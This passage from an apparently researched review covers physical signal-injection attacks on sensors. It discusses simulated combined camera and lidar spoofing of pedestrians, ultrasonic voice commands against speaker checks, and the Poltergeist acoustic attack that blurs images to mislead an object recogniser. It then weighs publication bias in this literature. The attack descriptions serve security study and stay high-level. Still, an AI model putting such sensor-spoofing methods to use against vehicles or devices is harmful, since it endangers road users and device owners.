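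Khan and colleagues then simulated an attack on a camera and a lidar at once. They pasted pictures of real pedestrians into recorded street scenes and added matching groups of points at the same positions in the lidar data. They conclude that an attacker who could produce such data would defeat software that combines the sensors at an early stage. The simulation comes close to assuming this result, because the software is supposed to report a pedestrian when both sensors show one.

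Producing the same data with real signals would be much harder. The attacker would have to aim at both sensors from 10 to 100 metres away and time the signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. Car cameras also have filters against infrared light, so an invisible laser would need far more power to affect them. Khan and colleagues acknowledge these obstacles and do not claim that the attack would work on a road.

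### Learned perception

Neural networks that interpret sound and images tolerate some noise, so a crude signal injection may have little effect on their output. Xiao and colleagues also say that a replayed ultrasonic command cannot easily pass an intelligent check of the speaker's identity. Later trials by Liu and colleagues with cloned voices show that such a check is easier to pass when the attacker has a few seconds of the owner's speech.

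An attacker can instead optimise a physical signal to cause a particular mistake, as with an adversarial example. Without access to the neural network's internal workings, the attacker can have a computer try many signals, using each result to choose the next. Ji and colleagues did this in their 2021 study *Poltergeist*, using sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser. The stabiliser moved to correct false motion, which blurred the picture, and the researchers searched for sounds whose blur would mislead an object recogniser. The attack needs weaknesses in both the stabiliser, which turns false motion into blur, and the neural network, which misreads the blurred picture.

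### Biases in the published evidence

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour an attack, which can make it look more practical than it is. For example, Zhang and colleagues aimed at whichever microphone worked best, and some radio experiments placed the antenna within a few centimetres of the target. Xiao and colleagues also note that some attacks may pose little threat to particular machines, citing a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues.

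Journals and conferences have more reason to publish a successful attack than a failed one. Taking the longest distance from each set of studies adds to this bias, because it selects the most favourable result from papers that already report successes. The reviews do not correct for this, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they cover some of the same experiments. For example, the reviews by Xiao's and Khan's groups both include Shen and colleagues' vehicle study. Three of Xiao's co-authors also helped write DolphinAttack, so their review partly scores their own work.

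Other biases may hide successful attacks. Criminals and intelligence agencies have no reason to publish their methods, and researchers limit their experiments to protect people, as Sugawara and colleagues did with their invisible laser.

Tests on old devices may overstate or understate the current risk, because manufacturers may have changed microphones, filters or recognisers since 2017, while attackers now have better transmitters and voice cloning. Khan and colleagues found a similar problem in vehicle research, where many studies rely on a few old driving datasets, such as KITTI, with little variety in weather or roads. A success rate measured on these datasets, or on an iPhone 4s, is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a product on sale in 2026.
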